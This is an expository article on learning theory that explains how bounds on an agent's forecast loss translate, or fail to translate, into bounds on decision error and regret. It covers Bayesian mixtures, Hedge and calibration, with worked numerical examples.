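# Prediction-loss bounds and decision-error bounds for learning agents

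## Prediction loss, decision error and regret

A learning agent acts repeatedly, observes some of the results, and uses them to act better. A prediction-loss bound limits how inaccurate the agent's forecasts can be over a run, while a decision-error bound limits how much reward it can lose by choosing badly. People who rely on an agent usually care about its choices, but the guarantees that hold under the weakest assumptions concern its forecasts. Getting from a guarantee about forecasts to one about choices takes further argument, which is short in some settings but ruled out by a counterexample in others.

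### The loop of action, observation and reward

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the rewards their actions bring. In each round the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number measuring how good the result is. Each action may depend on the whole history so far, and each observation and reward may depend on that history and the latest action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat this loop as an idealization because it puts the agent outside its environment, while a real agent is part of the world it acts on.

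Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) illustrates the loop with a bird that has three levers to step on. Each lever releases seeds or does nothing, and the bird cannot see the mechanism. The history is the record of levers used and results so far. Formally, an environment is a function that takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the next observation. Each lever may have a fixed chance of releasing seeds, or the chance may depend on the history. For example, one lever might work half the time if the bird used it last and every time otherwise. The agent's policy is a function that takes a history and gives probabilities for the next action.

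A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. Suppose the bird starts by flipping a coin between levers 1 and 2, and lever 1 gives seeds four times in five. Then "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability of a longer history is a product of more such factors, so every policy has a definite expected total reward in every environment. If the run never ends, the total may be infinite, so theorists weight each round a little less than the one before. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights shrink, and a patient agent has a factor close to 1.

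### Scoring a forecast and scoring a choice

Prediction loss is the penalty a forecast receives once the outcome is known. Let p be the forecast probability of rain. Squared loss is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry. Logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If p is 0.6, rain gives a squared loss of 0.16 and a logarithmic loss of 0.51, and a dry day gives 0.36 and 0.92. Squared loss is never more than 1, but logarithmic loss has no upper limit and is infinite when something forecast with probability zero happens.

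Even a perfect forecaster has some loss, because the weather is uncertain. If the true chance of rain is q, the expected squared loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the excess loss, (p − q)², depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when p = q; the term q(1 − q) remains for any forecast. The true probability therefore minimizes the expected loss. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) defines them this way. Logarithmic loss is also proper.

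Decision error is the reward lost in one round by choosing a worse action than the comparator would have chosen. The comparator is the policy or value we measure the agent against, for now an agent that knows q. In a game with even stakes, the agent calls "rain" or "dry" each day and earns 1 if the call is right. It calls rain whenever its forecast is above one half. On one day the true chance of rain is 0.4 and the forecast is 0.6. The agent calls rain and earns 0.4 on average, while calling dry would have earned 0.6, so its decision error is 0.2. On another day the true chance is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.9. The agent calls rain, as the comparator would, so its decision error is zero.

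| True chance of rain | Forecast | Excess squared loss | Excess logarithmic loss | Decision error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0 |

The forecast of 0.9 is worse by both prediction scores, but it causes no decision error. So the size of a prediction error does not determine the size of the decision error.

The reason is that squared loss reflects decisions at many thresholds, while the weather game has only one. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes a 1989 result by Schervish that any proper score equals the expected payoff from a range of yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold. For squared loss, the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose a bet on rain wins 2 − 2t on a wet day and loses 2t on a dry one, so that it is worth taking when the chance of rain exceeds t. If the true chance is q, an agent with forecast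 p decides wrongly only when t lies between p and q, and the mistake lowers its expected payoff by 2|q − t|. With a forecast of 0.6 and a true chance of 0.4, the mistakes cover a fifth of the thresholds and lose 0.2 on average, which gives the excess squared loss of 0.04. With a forecast of 0.9 and a true chance of 0.6, they cover three tenths of the thresholds and lose 0.3 on average, which gives 0.09. The weather game's threshold of 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 but not between 0.6 and 0.9, so only the first forecast leads to a wrong decision there.

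A small enough prediction error does limit the damage, though. If the agent makes the wrong call, one half must lie between p and q, so q is no further from one half than it is from p. The decision error is twice the distance from q to one half, and therefore

decision error ≤ 2|p − q| = 2 × √(excess squared loss).

*When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) contains essentially this proof for a program that must decide when to use a skill. It also shows that the decision is correct if the prediction error is smaller than the distance between the true chance and the threshold. With a true chance of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, any forecast less than 0.1 from the true chance produces the right decision. The bound on decision error is weak because it depends on the square root of the excess squared loss. An excess loss of 0.01 still allows a decision error of 0.2, and lowering the bound to 0.02 requires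 an excess loss of 0.0001.

This argument works because a forecast of the weather also predicts what both calls will earn. With many actions, the same argument needs a predicted reward for each one. Suppose every prediction is within ε of the true reward, and the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The best action's true reward is at most ε above its prediction, and the chosen action's true reward is at most ε below its prediction, so the agent loses at most 2ε. This bound is not guaranteed if only some of the predictions are accurate. For example, a bird might correctly expect seeds from lever 1 half the time, but expect them from lever 2 only three times in ten when the true rate is nine in ten. The bird can keep stepping on lever 1 forever, and it will lose an average of 0.4 a round even though it predicts the seed rate of the lever it uses perfectly.

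One can also score forecasts by the decisions they lead to. In the weather game, a forecast would get one point whenever it falls on the correct side of one half. This score is also proper, but it is coarse, since moving a forecast from 0.6 to 0.9 does not change it. More generally, *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) sets out a correspondence between bounded proper scores for a yes-or-no outcome and decision problems with bounded payoffs. A guarantee in the score that corresponds to a decision problem is also a guarantee about decisions in that problem. The error is to prove a bound in squared or logarithmic loss and then read it as a bound for whatever decision the agent faces.

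### Regret and the comparator

Regret is decision error added up over all rounds. An agent with a decision error of 0.2 a day has a regret of 20 after a hundred days. When an agent's actions affect the options available later, regret is the comparator policy's expected total reward over the whole run minus that of the agent's policy. The comparator in Gelb's introduction is the best policy for the actual environment, the one an all-knowing bird would follow.

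Many theorems use a weaker comparator, and the choice can greatly change the regret. Suppose that over ten days the weather alternates between rain and dry, and the agent calls rain every day. It is right five times. The best constant call, picked with hindsight, is also right five times, so the agent has no regret against it. Against an agent that knows the pattern, the regret is 5. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) uses regret against the best constant call, under the name external regret, and shows that for yes-or-no outcomes it is equivalent to regret under the matching proper score.

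Suppose also that the agent's forecasts were 0.9 on the wet days and 0.6 on the dry ones. The forecasts distinguished wet days from dry ones, but the agent's decision rule didn't use the difference. Swap regret is what an agent could have gained by consistently replacing every use of one action with another. It is still zero here, because the agent used only one action and switching to "dry" throughout would have earned the same 5. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses a stricter notion that lets the replacement depend on the forecast. Calling rain after 0.9 and dry after 0.6 would have earned 10, so by that measure the regret is 5 again.

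Guarantees also differ in when they apply. A finite-time guarantee bounds regret for each run length. For instance, if regret after T rounds is at most √T, then the average regret per round is at most 0.1 after a hundred rounds and 0.01 after ten thousand. An asymptotic guarantee concerns only the limit. An agent that makes every decision wrongly for its first million days and none wrongly afterwards satisfies it, because its average regret goes to zero. The definition of a learnable class is asymptotic. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) defines a class as learnable if some family of policies has regret that goes to zero under every hypothesis in the class as the discount factor goes to 1. Separate theorems address how fast the regret falls.

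A predictor can be optimal in the limit without having a small loss. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, shows that for any set of possible data sources, however large, some predictor attains the lowest worst-case average loss possible in the limit, but this loss may be above zero.

### Hypotheses, priors and realizability

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of its environment that it considers. A Bayesian learner also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any data come in. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. If the class contains two hypotheses, a 0.4 chance of rain every day and a 0.6 chance every day, with equal weights, the first forecast is 0.5. After one wet day, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the rainier hypothesis to 0.6, and the next forecast is 0.6 × 0.6 +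 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. When the hypotheses describe whole environments, the agent's Bayesian regret is the average of its regret under each one, weighted by the prior.

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the learner's hypothesis class. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. If the true chance of rain is 0.4 or 0.6, the assumption holds for the class above, and the forecasts will converge to the true chance. If rainy and dry days alternate, neither hypothesis is true, and the learner's model is misspecified.

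Misspecification is normal for an agent acting in the real world. Alex Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), point out that a learner cannot use an exact description of the world because that would take more computation than the learner has, since the world contains the learner itself and possibly other, more complex agents. Matolcsi adds that a complete self-model raises a logical difficulty, because the agent could adopt the policy of doing the opposite of whatever the model predicted. He also shows that low regret under every hypothesis in a class implies nothing about behaviour in an environment outside that class.

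### The claim about bounding decision error

Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, an advertisement for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism, wrote that standard Bayesian decision theory and logical induction can both limit predictive error but that "bounding decision error appears challenging for these approaches". (A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit those probabilities without limit.) In the discussion below the post, he explained that proving good loss bounds for the Bayesian approach requires assuming that some hypothesis in the prior is true. He knew of no result for logical induction like the infra-Bayesian ones, though he thought something might be possible. Kosoy, who originated most of infra-Bayesianism, holds that logical induction has no interesting guarantees in reinforcement learning.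 She told the podcast AXRP (2021) that her own framework is meant to handle non-realizability in that setting. It does so with hypotheses that each give a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution a Bayesian hypothesis gives.

Demski's remark about loss bounds makes sense for loss of reward, but it would be wrong for prediction loss. His survey with Garrabrant describes a prediction bound that needs no true hypothesis. Under this bound, a Bayesian mixture's logarithmic loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the hypothesis's prior weight. The survey's test case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable. However, the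 known optimality results for its actions all assume realizability, and Demski and Garrabrant say they do not know whether AIXI acts well without it.

The phrase "appears challenging" accurately describes the state of the proofs. Work by other researchers is consistent with it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) builds each of its decision algorithms partly on a prediction or estimation method and uses that method's guarantee. It proves, for realizable problems, that low prediction regret implies accurate estimates. However, the claim is too broad without qualification, because the weather game turns a prediction bound into a decision bound with a square root, regardless of where the forecast came from.

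### Questions to ask of a claimed guarantee

Whether a decision guarantee holds depends on the setting, which a few questions can identify. They are best answered in the order below, because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

1. Do the agent's actions affect the outcomes? Calling rain leaves the weather alone, so one forecast serves for both calls. A shop's price changes how many people buy, and the shop needs a separate forecast of sales for each price it might set.

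2. Would an untried action give the agent information it cannot get otherwise? Someone who calls "dry" still finds out what "rain" would have earned. A bird on lever 1 learns nothing about lever 2, and if it always steps on whichever lever looks best at the moment it may never find out.

3. Can the agent undo its mistakes? Trying things out is a sound way to learn only if a bad trial costs a limited amount. In a trap, one action causes a loss that no later action can repair. Matolcsi's example is death, and by his account neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good answer to what an agent should do when traps are possible.

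4. Is some hypothesis in the class true? If a proof assumes so, someone has to argue that the assumption holds for the environment in question, and a large class is no argument by itself. If a proof does without the assumption, it puts another condition in its place, and that condition needs the same scrutiny.

5. What is the comparator? The agent that called rain through ten days of alternating weather had zero regret against the best constant call and was wrong half the time. A worst-case value, the comparator in infra-Bayesian results, can also be low enough that an agent matches it and still earns much less than it could have.

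## Turning a prediction bound into a decision bound when actions do not affect outcomes

When an agent's actions do not affect outcomes, the agent can use one forecast to evaluate every action, including those it has never taken. A Bayesian learner's prediction bound then gives a decision bound in a few steps. The first step holds for any data, but the rest require the hypothesis class to contain a true hypothesis.

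### The prediction bound for a Bayesian mixture

Suppose a Bayesian learner's class is a finite or infinite list, in which hypothesis h has prior weight w(h) and gives a run of outcomes the probability P_h. The mixture, which is the weighted average of the hypotheses, gives that run the probability

P_mix(data) = Σ w(h) × P_h(data), summed over all hypotheses.

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

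P_mix(data) ≥ w(h) × P_h(data).

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to its outcomes one by one. Minus the logarithm of that product is the forecaster's total logarithmic loss. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides therefore gives

log loss of the mixture ≤ log loss of h + ln(1/w(h)).

For example, suppose one hypothesis gives a 0.4 chance of rain every day, the other gives 0.6, and the two have equal weights. If it rains on seven days out of ten, the rainier hypothesis has a total logarithmic loss of 6.325 and the mixture has 6.838. The difference of 0.513 is below the bound of ln 2 (about 0.693), which would be the same after ten million days. The derivation makes no assumption about the source of the data, so the bound also holds if neither hypothesis is true.

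Solomonoff induction applies this bound to a very large class of hypotheses. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter credits Ray Solomonoff with the idea of averaging over computer programs, with less weight on longer ones. Leonid Levin defined a closely related mixture over all semicomputable distributions, those that a program can approximate from below. If a hypothesis's shortest program is K bits long, its weight is 2^−K, and the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most K ln 2. For a program of 1,000 bits, the excess is at most 693, or less than 0.001 per observation over a million observations. In the long run, Solomonoff induction predicts almost as well as any computable forecaster on any data. No computer can run it exactly, so a practical version must use a smaller class.

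### From forecasts to decisions

Hutter uses the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. If the forecast chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2p for the umbrella and p for the sunglasses, so the agent takes the umbrella when p is above 0.125. Suppose the forecast is 0.2 but the true chance is 0.1. The agent takes the umbrella, but the true expected loss is 0.12 for the umbrella and 0.10 for the sunglasses, so its decision error is 0.02.

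Now take any decision problem with losses between 0 and 1, and suppose that a hypothesis with prior weight w is true. The comparator is an agent that knows this hypothesis and always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. In a given round, let q stand for the true probabilities of the outcomes and p for the mixture's. The mixture's expected excess logarithmic loss in that round is

d = Σ q ln(q/p), summed over the outcomes.

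This quantity is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between q and p. The mixture's total loss exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most ln(1/w) on every run of data. The same limit holds on average, so the expected sum of d over all rounds is at most ln(1/w).

The forecast error in one round limits the decision error in that round. The total variation distance between p and q is half the sum of |p − q| over the outcomes. Because losses range over at most 1, each action's expected loss under p is within this distance of its true expected loss. The agent takes the action with the lowest expected loss under p, so its decision error is at most twice the distance, just as it is at most 2ε when all predicted rewards are within ε of the truth. In the umbrella example, the distance is 0.1, so the bound is 0.2, ten times the actual decision error.

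Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(d/2). The decision error in a round is therefore at most 2√(d/2), which equals √(2d).

It remains to add up the rounds. For a given total of d, the sum of the square roots is largest when the total is spread evenly. If each of T rounds has a share of ln(1/w)/T, then

regret ≤ T × √(2 ln(1/w)/T) = √(2T ln(1/w)).

Averaging over runs does not raise this limit, because the square root is a concave function.

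With w = 2^−10, or about one in a thousand, ln(1/w) is 6.93. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is at most about 372, or 0.037 a round. Excess logarithmic loss is at most 0.0007 a round. The decision bound is much weaker than this prediction bound because of the square root, and it falls to 0.01 a round only after about 139,000 rounds. For Solomonoff induction with a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, the decision bound is still 0.37 a round after 10,000 rounds. It is above 1 for the first 1,386 rounds, so every agent satisfies it during that period.

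A single run can do worse than the average. By Markov's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the sum of d over a run stays below 20 times 6.93. The corresponding limit on regret is 1,665 instead of 372. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends the expected bound on d to a countably infinite set of outcomes, then discusses bounds that hold with high probability.

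### The published bounds and their assumptions

Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, a survey, make this conversion for any forecaster whose expected excess logarithmic loss is small under every source in a class. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, restates their result as

regret ≤ B × √(2TD),

where losses lie between 0 and B, and D is the expected excess logarithmic loss over T rounds. For a Bayesian mixture, D is at most ln(1/w). Merhav and Feder note that the bound can be loose, and that some linear predictors do better under squared error.

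Their version also covers classes with a continuous parameter, where each hypothesis has weight zero and ln(1/w) is infinite. Suppose the chance of rain is fixed but unknown, and the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. After k wet days out of t, the mixture forecasts rain with probability (k + 1)/(t + 2), which is Laplace's rule. Let C be the number of T-day sequences with k wet days. The mixture assigns each of these sequences a probability of 1/((T + 1)C). Under any fixed chance of rain they are all equally likely, so each has probability at most 1/C. The mixture's excess logarithmic loss is therefore at most ln(T + 1). For 10,000 days, this limit is 9.2 and the decision bound is 429.

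Hutter also proves a sharper bound, which depends on how much the comparator itself loses. If L is the comparator's expected total loss, then

regret ≤ D + √(4LD + D²) ≤ 2D + 2√(LD).

The theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes, a finite or countable class of hypotheses that contains the true one, losses between 0 and 1, and actions that do not affect the environment. With D = 6.93 and T = 10,000, the two bounds compare as follows.

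| Comparator's expected total loss | Hutter's bound on regret | Merhav and Feder's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 372 |
| 100 | 60 | 372 |
| 1,000 | 174 | 372 |
| 5,000 | 379 | 372 |

Hutter's bound is much better when an informed agent would rarely lose anything. In the first row it doesn't grow with T. For right-or-wrong predictions of a deterministic sequence, there is an even lower bound. Whenever the agent predicts wrongly, the mixture gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so its logarithmic loss in that round was at least ln 2. Its total loss is at most ln(1/w), so the agent makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, which is 10 in this example.

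The square root is unavoidable without further assumptions. Hutter constructs a class in which the chance of rain each day is slightly above or slightly below one half, with one hypothesis for every possible pattern of above and below over n days. If all the hypotheses have equal weight, past weather carries no information about later days, and the mixture always forecasts one half. An agent that breaks every tie the wrong way has almost exactly the regret the bound allows. Any other deterministic predictor has at least about half that regret under some hypothesis in the class.

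Assuming a margin around the threshold does help. If the true chance of rain is always more than 0.1 away from one half, a wrong call requires a forecast error of more than 0.1, and the mixture can't make many errors that large. Hutter's limit on regret is then ln(1/w)/0.1², or 693, however long the run. The general bound is lower at 10,000 rounds, where it is 372, but it rises to 3,723 at a million rounds.

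### Where the proof needs a true hypothesis

The conversion uses the true probabilities twice. The distance d measures how far the mixture's forecast is from them, and decision error is a difference in expected loss under them. The comparison of logarithmic losses doesn't involve the true probabilities. If no hypothesis in the class is true, the mixture can match every hypothesis in logarithmic loss and still be far from the true probabilities.

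For example, an agent might start with a weight of 0.55 on the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.45 on the 0.4 hypothesis, while the days alternate between dry and wet, starting with dry. Its first forecast is a 0.51 chance of rain, so it predicts rain, and the day is dry. Bayes' rule then lowers the weight of the rainier hypothesis to about 0.45, and the forecast falls to 0.49. The agent predicts a dry day, and it rains. The wet day restores the original weights, so the same two errors repeat.

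The agent is wrong every day. Yet after any even number of days, both hypotheses and the mixture have assigned the data the same probability, so the mixture's excess logarithmic loss over each hypothesis is zero. Predicting rain every day would have been right half the time, so after 10,000 days the agent's regret against that constant prediction is 5,000. Against a hypothesis that predicts the alternation with certainty, the mixture's excess logarithmic loss grows without limit, at about 0.71 a day. The conversion requires this last excess to be small.

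Hutter also covers the case where the truth is outside the class but close to one of its members. The bound on D becomes ln(1/w) + c, where w is that member's weight and c is an upper bound on the relative entropy between the truth and that member over the whole run. This is useful only if c stays small as the run gets longer. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6 every day and the nearest hypothesis gives 0.58. The relative entropy is only 0.0008 a day, but it adds up. With w = 2^−10, the regret bound at 10,000 days rises from 372 to 551, and the average bound never falls below 0.04 a day.

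### Weighting experts by the loss of the task

An agent can avoid converting a prediction bound into a decision bound by scoring its sources of advice on the losses from the actions they recommend, as in the Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. In each round, N experts each recommend an action, and Hedge follows one expert at random, with probability proportional to exp(−η × the expert's total loss so far), where η sets how quickly an expert loses influence after bad advice. Once the outcome is known, the agent calculates the loss each recommendation would have caused, on a scale from 0 to 1.

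The proof resembles the one for the Bayesian mixture. Let W be the average of exp(−η × total loss) over the experts, which starts at 1. If the best expert's total loss after T rounds is L*, its own term keeps W at or above exp(−ηL*)/N. In each round, W is multiplied by the average of exp(−η × loss) under Hedge's current probabilities. By Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8), where m is Hedge's expected loss in that round. Let L be the sum of these expected losses. Multiplying the factors for T rounds gives

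exp(−ηL*)/N ≤ exp(−ηL + η²T/8),

and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and the regret is at most about 186, or 0.019 per round. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm and its past choices, provided the opponent can't see the current random draw.

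In the alternating weather, suppose Hedge has two experts, one that always predicts rain and one that always predicts dry weather. Over 10,000 days it makes at most 5,059 mistakes on average, while the Bayesian agent makes 10,000. If a third expert predicts the opposite of yesterday's weather, the limit falls to about 75, because the limit depends on how many mistakes the best expert makes.

An agent must randomize to guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* proves that for any predictor, there are payoffs and a sequence of outcomes for which always taking the best action under the forecast gives constant average regret. The agent can instead choose at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with expected payoff. Even with forecasts based on simple counts of past outcomes, this rule makes average regret go to zero on any sequence.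 Some other predictors still cause high regret with this rule, but an arbitrarily small change to the predictor corrects this if the predictor can use the whole history. Merhav and Feder report that randomizing considerably slows convergence in yes-or-no prediction.

Bayesian updating is exponential weighting with logarithmic loss and η = 1. In that case exp(−loss) is the probability an expert gave to the outcome, so the experts' weights are the Bayesian posterior weights. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, study how closely a forecaster can match the best of finitely many experts for general loss functions, not only logarithmic loss. According to Merhav and Feder, the regret for logarithmic and squared loss can stay below a constant times ln N however long the run. Other losses, including the right-or-wrong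 loss of the weather game, do not allow this.

The Bayesian limit of 372 is relative to an agent that knows the truth, while Hedge's limit of 186 is relative to the best of the experts, all of whom may be poor. If one of 1,000 hypotheses is true and each hypothesis has an expert acting on it, the informed agent is among the experts, so Hedge's limit also holds relative to that agent. However, Hedge needs the task's losses while it learns, and the weights it learns for umbrellas may be wrong for another decision. A Bayesian forecast works for any bounded loss if one of its hypotheses is true. Calibrated forecasts, whose probabilities match observed frequencies, can also be used for more than one decision, and they don't require a true hypothesis.

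### How to tell that the conversion does not apply

The proof compares two actions under one forecast and one set of true probabilities, so it does not cover a shop whose price affects its sales. There, the mixture bound limits logarithmic loss only on sales at the prices the shop charged, and the forecast for the comparator's price can be badly wrong without adding to that loss. One can check for this problem by writing the losses as a table of actions against outcomes, as in the umbrella example, and asking whether the outcome probabilities are the same for every action. Hedge has a related requirement, since its update uses the loss that every expert would have had. It can't run unchanged with bandit feedback, where the agent sees only the result of its own action.

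A bound on logarithmic loss may be relative to the best hypothesis in the class or to the true process. The square-root formula needs a bound relative to the true process. A low measured loss on test data is not enough to determine the excess loss relative to the true process, because the measurement also includes the loss that no forecaster could avoid. If outcomes are nearly certain given the right information, even a small measured loss may be mostly excess.

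The limit also grows in proportion to the largest possible loss, so if that loss is 1,000 instead of 1, the limit of 372 becomes 372,000. If losses are unbounded, the formula gives no guarantee. A guarantee in squared loss gives a weaker decision bound when there are many outcomes, because with N outcomes the sum of |p − q| can be as large as √N times the square root of the summed squared errors. For 10,000 outcomes that factor is 100.

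Finally, the agent must take the action with the lowest expected loss under its forecast. Suppose it carries an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is above one half. On a day when the forecast and the true chance are both 0.4, it wears sunglasses, which have an expected loss of 0.40, compared with 0.18 for the umbrella. The decision error is therefore 0.22 even though the forecast is perfect.

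## Forecasts calibrated for the decisions that use them

A weather service publishes one forecast for farmers, traders and pilots without knowing what each of them stands to lose. It cannot run Hedge for them, because Hedge needs the losses of a particular task. Calibrated forecasts guarantee low regret for every user. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that low regret under a single score, such as squared loss, does not guarantee this.

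### Calibration and swap regret

Rain forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.2, on 70% of the days with a forecast of 0.7, and so on for every value the forecaster uses. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is the gap between each forecast value and the observed frequency of rain on days with that forecast, averaged over all days.

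A user best-responds to a forecast by taking the action that would have the highest expected payoff if the forecast were the true probability. In 1997 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra connected calibration to swap regret, which is how much the user could have gained by consistently swapping one action for another. As stated in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the connection is that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no user who best-responds to them has swap regret, whatever the user's payoffs.

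One direction takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose the forecasts are calibrated, and take all the days with forecast p. It rains on a fraction p of them, so an action that pays u₁ in the rain and u₀ on a dry day earns an average of

p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₀.

This is the expected payoff that the user calculated from the forecast, and the user took the action with the highest value, so no other action would have earned more on those days. The days on which the user took a particular action make up one or more of these groups, so replacing that action on all of them wouldn't have earned more either.

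For the other direction, we need only one user whom miscalibrated forecasts harm. Suppose a user names a number a each day and earns 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The user's best response to a forecast is to repeat it. If it rains with frequency f on the days when the forecast is p, the user would have earned (p − f)² more per day on average by naming f instead of p, which is a positive gain unless p equals f.

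### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster issues only two values over twenty days, and both are too extreme.

| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The expected calibration error is 0.2. Three users best-respond to these forecasts. The first plays the weather game, earning 1 for a correct call. The second is a trader who can cover a market stall for 0.3 a day or leave it open and lose 1 if it rains. The third plays the weather game but can take a guaranteed 0.79 instead of making a call.

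| User | Action at 0.2 | Action at 0.8 | Best replacement | Swap regret over 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather game | Call dry | Call rain | None | 0 |
| Trader | Leave open | Cover | Cover instead of leaving open | 1 |
| Weather game with a sure payment | Call dry | Call rain | Decline instead of calling | 3.8 |

The first user is right on 12 days, and neither replacement would raise that number. The trader loses 4 on the days the stall is left open, when covering it would have cost 3. The third user expects 0.8 from each call, so never declines, and earns 12 in total. Declining every day would have earned 15.8. Forecasts that do one user no harm can therefore lead another to make worse decisions.

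### Calibration Decision Loss

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines the Calibration Decision Loss as the largest average swap regret over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. In the example, the third user's average swap regret approaches 0.2 a day as the sure payment approaches 0.8, and no other task gives more, so the Calibration Decision Loss is 0.2. Hu and Wu show that a linear program can compute the loss efficiently from a record of forecasts and outcomes.

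They also prove that it always lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. A forecaster with an expected calibration error of 0.01 therefore guarantees every user an average swap regret of at most 0.02 times the range of that user's payoffs. The actual regret may be much lower. Suppose a forecaster uses a hundred values, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, each on 100 days out of 10,000, and every value is wrong by 0.1, so the expected calibration error is 0.1. In the weather game, an error matters only if the forecast and the observed frequency lie on opposite sides of one half, which requires a forecast within 0.1 of one half. Even if all of those forecasts are wrong in the harmful direction, the errors reduce the payoff by at most 0.02 a day on average.

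This difference affects how fast a forecaster can improve. No deterministic forecaster can guarantee calibration on every sequence, because an opponent who knows the forecast can make the day dry whenever the forecast is above one half and wet otherwise, which keeps the expected calibration error at one half or more. A forecaster who randomizes can do better, provided the opponent doesn't see the random draw. With Foster and Vohra's 1998 method, the expected error falls as T^(−1/3) over T rounds. Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no method can make it fall faster than T^(−0.472), and Dagan and colleagues have since improved both results. Hu and Wu's method makes the Calibration Decision Loss fall as (log T)/√T, which is faster than any method can reduce the expected calibration error. This rate is close to the best possible, because independent coin flips force a loss of about 1/√T. These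 rates leave out constant factors, so they don't give the size of the loss after a given number of rounds.

The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into about √T/log T bins. For each bin, it tracks how far its forecasts have been too high or too low, and it gives more weight to the bins and directions where the bias has been largest. It then draws a forecast from a distribution chosen so that the weighted bias hardly grows on average, whether or not it rains. As a result, a bin with n forecasts has a bias of roughly 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors and the width of the bin. Bins far from a user's threshold can have this much bias without affecting that user's decisions.

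### Low ordinary regret for every user

U-calibration is a weaker requirement. Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error as the largest regret that any user with bounded payoffs could have relative to the best fixed action in hindsight. Every user's average regret goes to zero if and only if the average U-calibration error does. Calibrated forecasts meet this condition, but so do some miscalibrated ones. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster says 0.75 before every wet day and 0.25 before every dry day, with equal numbers of each. No user would have done better with a fixed action than by following these forecasts, so the U-calibration error is zero. But the user who names a number each day could have gained 0.0625 a day by replacing 0.25 with 0 and 0.75 with 1.

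U-calibration is a weaker requirement than full calibration and is easier to meet. With two possible outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues keep the total error over T rounds within a constant times √T. For K outcomes, their bound is proportional to K√T, and Luo and colleagues lowered it in 2024 to √(KT), which is the best possible in the worst case. Established methods for full calibration have a total error of about T^(K/(K+1)). For ten outcomes and 10,000 rounds, these formulas give about 316 for U-calibration and 4,300 for full calibration, leaving out constants.

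Some users could get regret below √T by learning for themselves. Under squared loss, for example, forecasting the average of past outcomes gives regret of only about log T. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* that earlier U-calibration methods do not achieve this rate. If it never rains, the original two-outcome method still forecasts rain with certainty at least 12% of the time during roughly the first √T rounds. Over a million rounds, this adds at least 119 to the total squared loss, while the average of past outcomes would be right every round.

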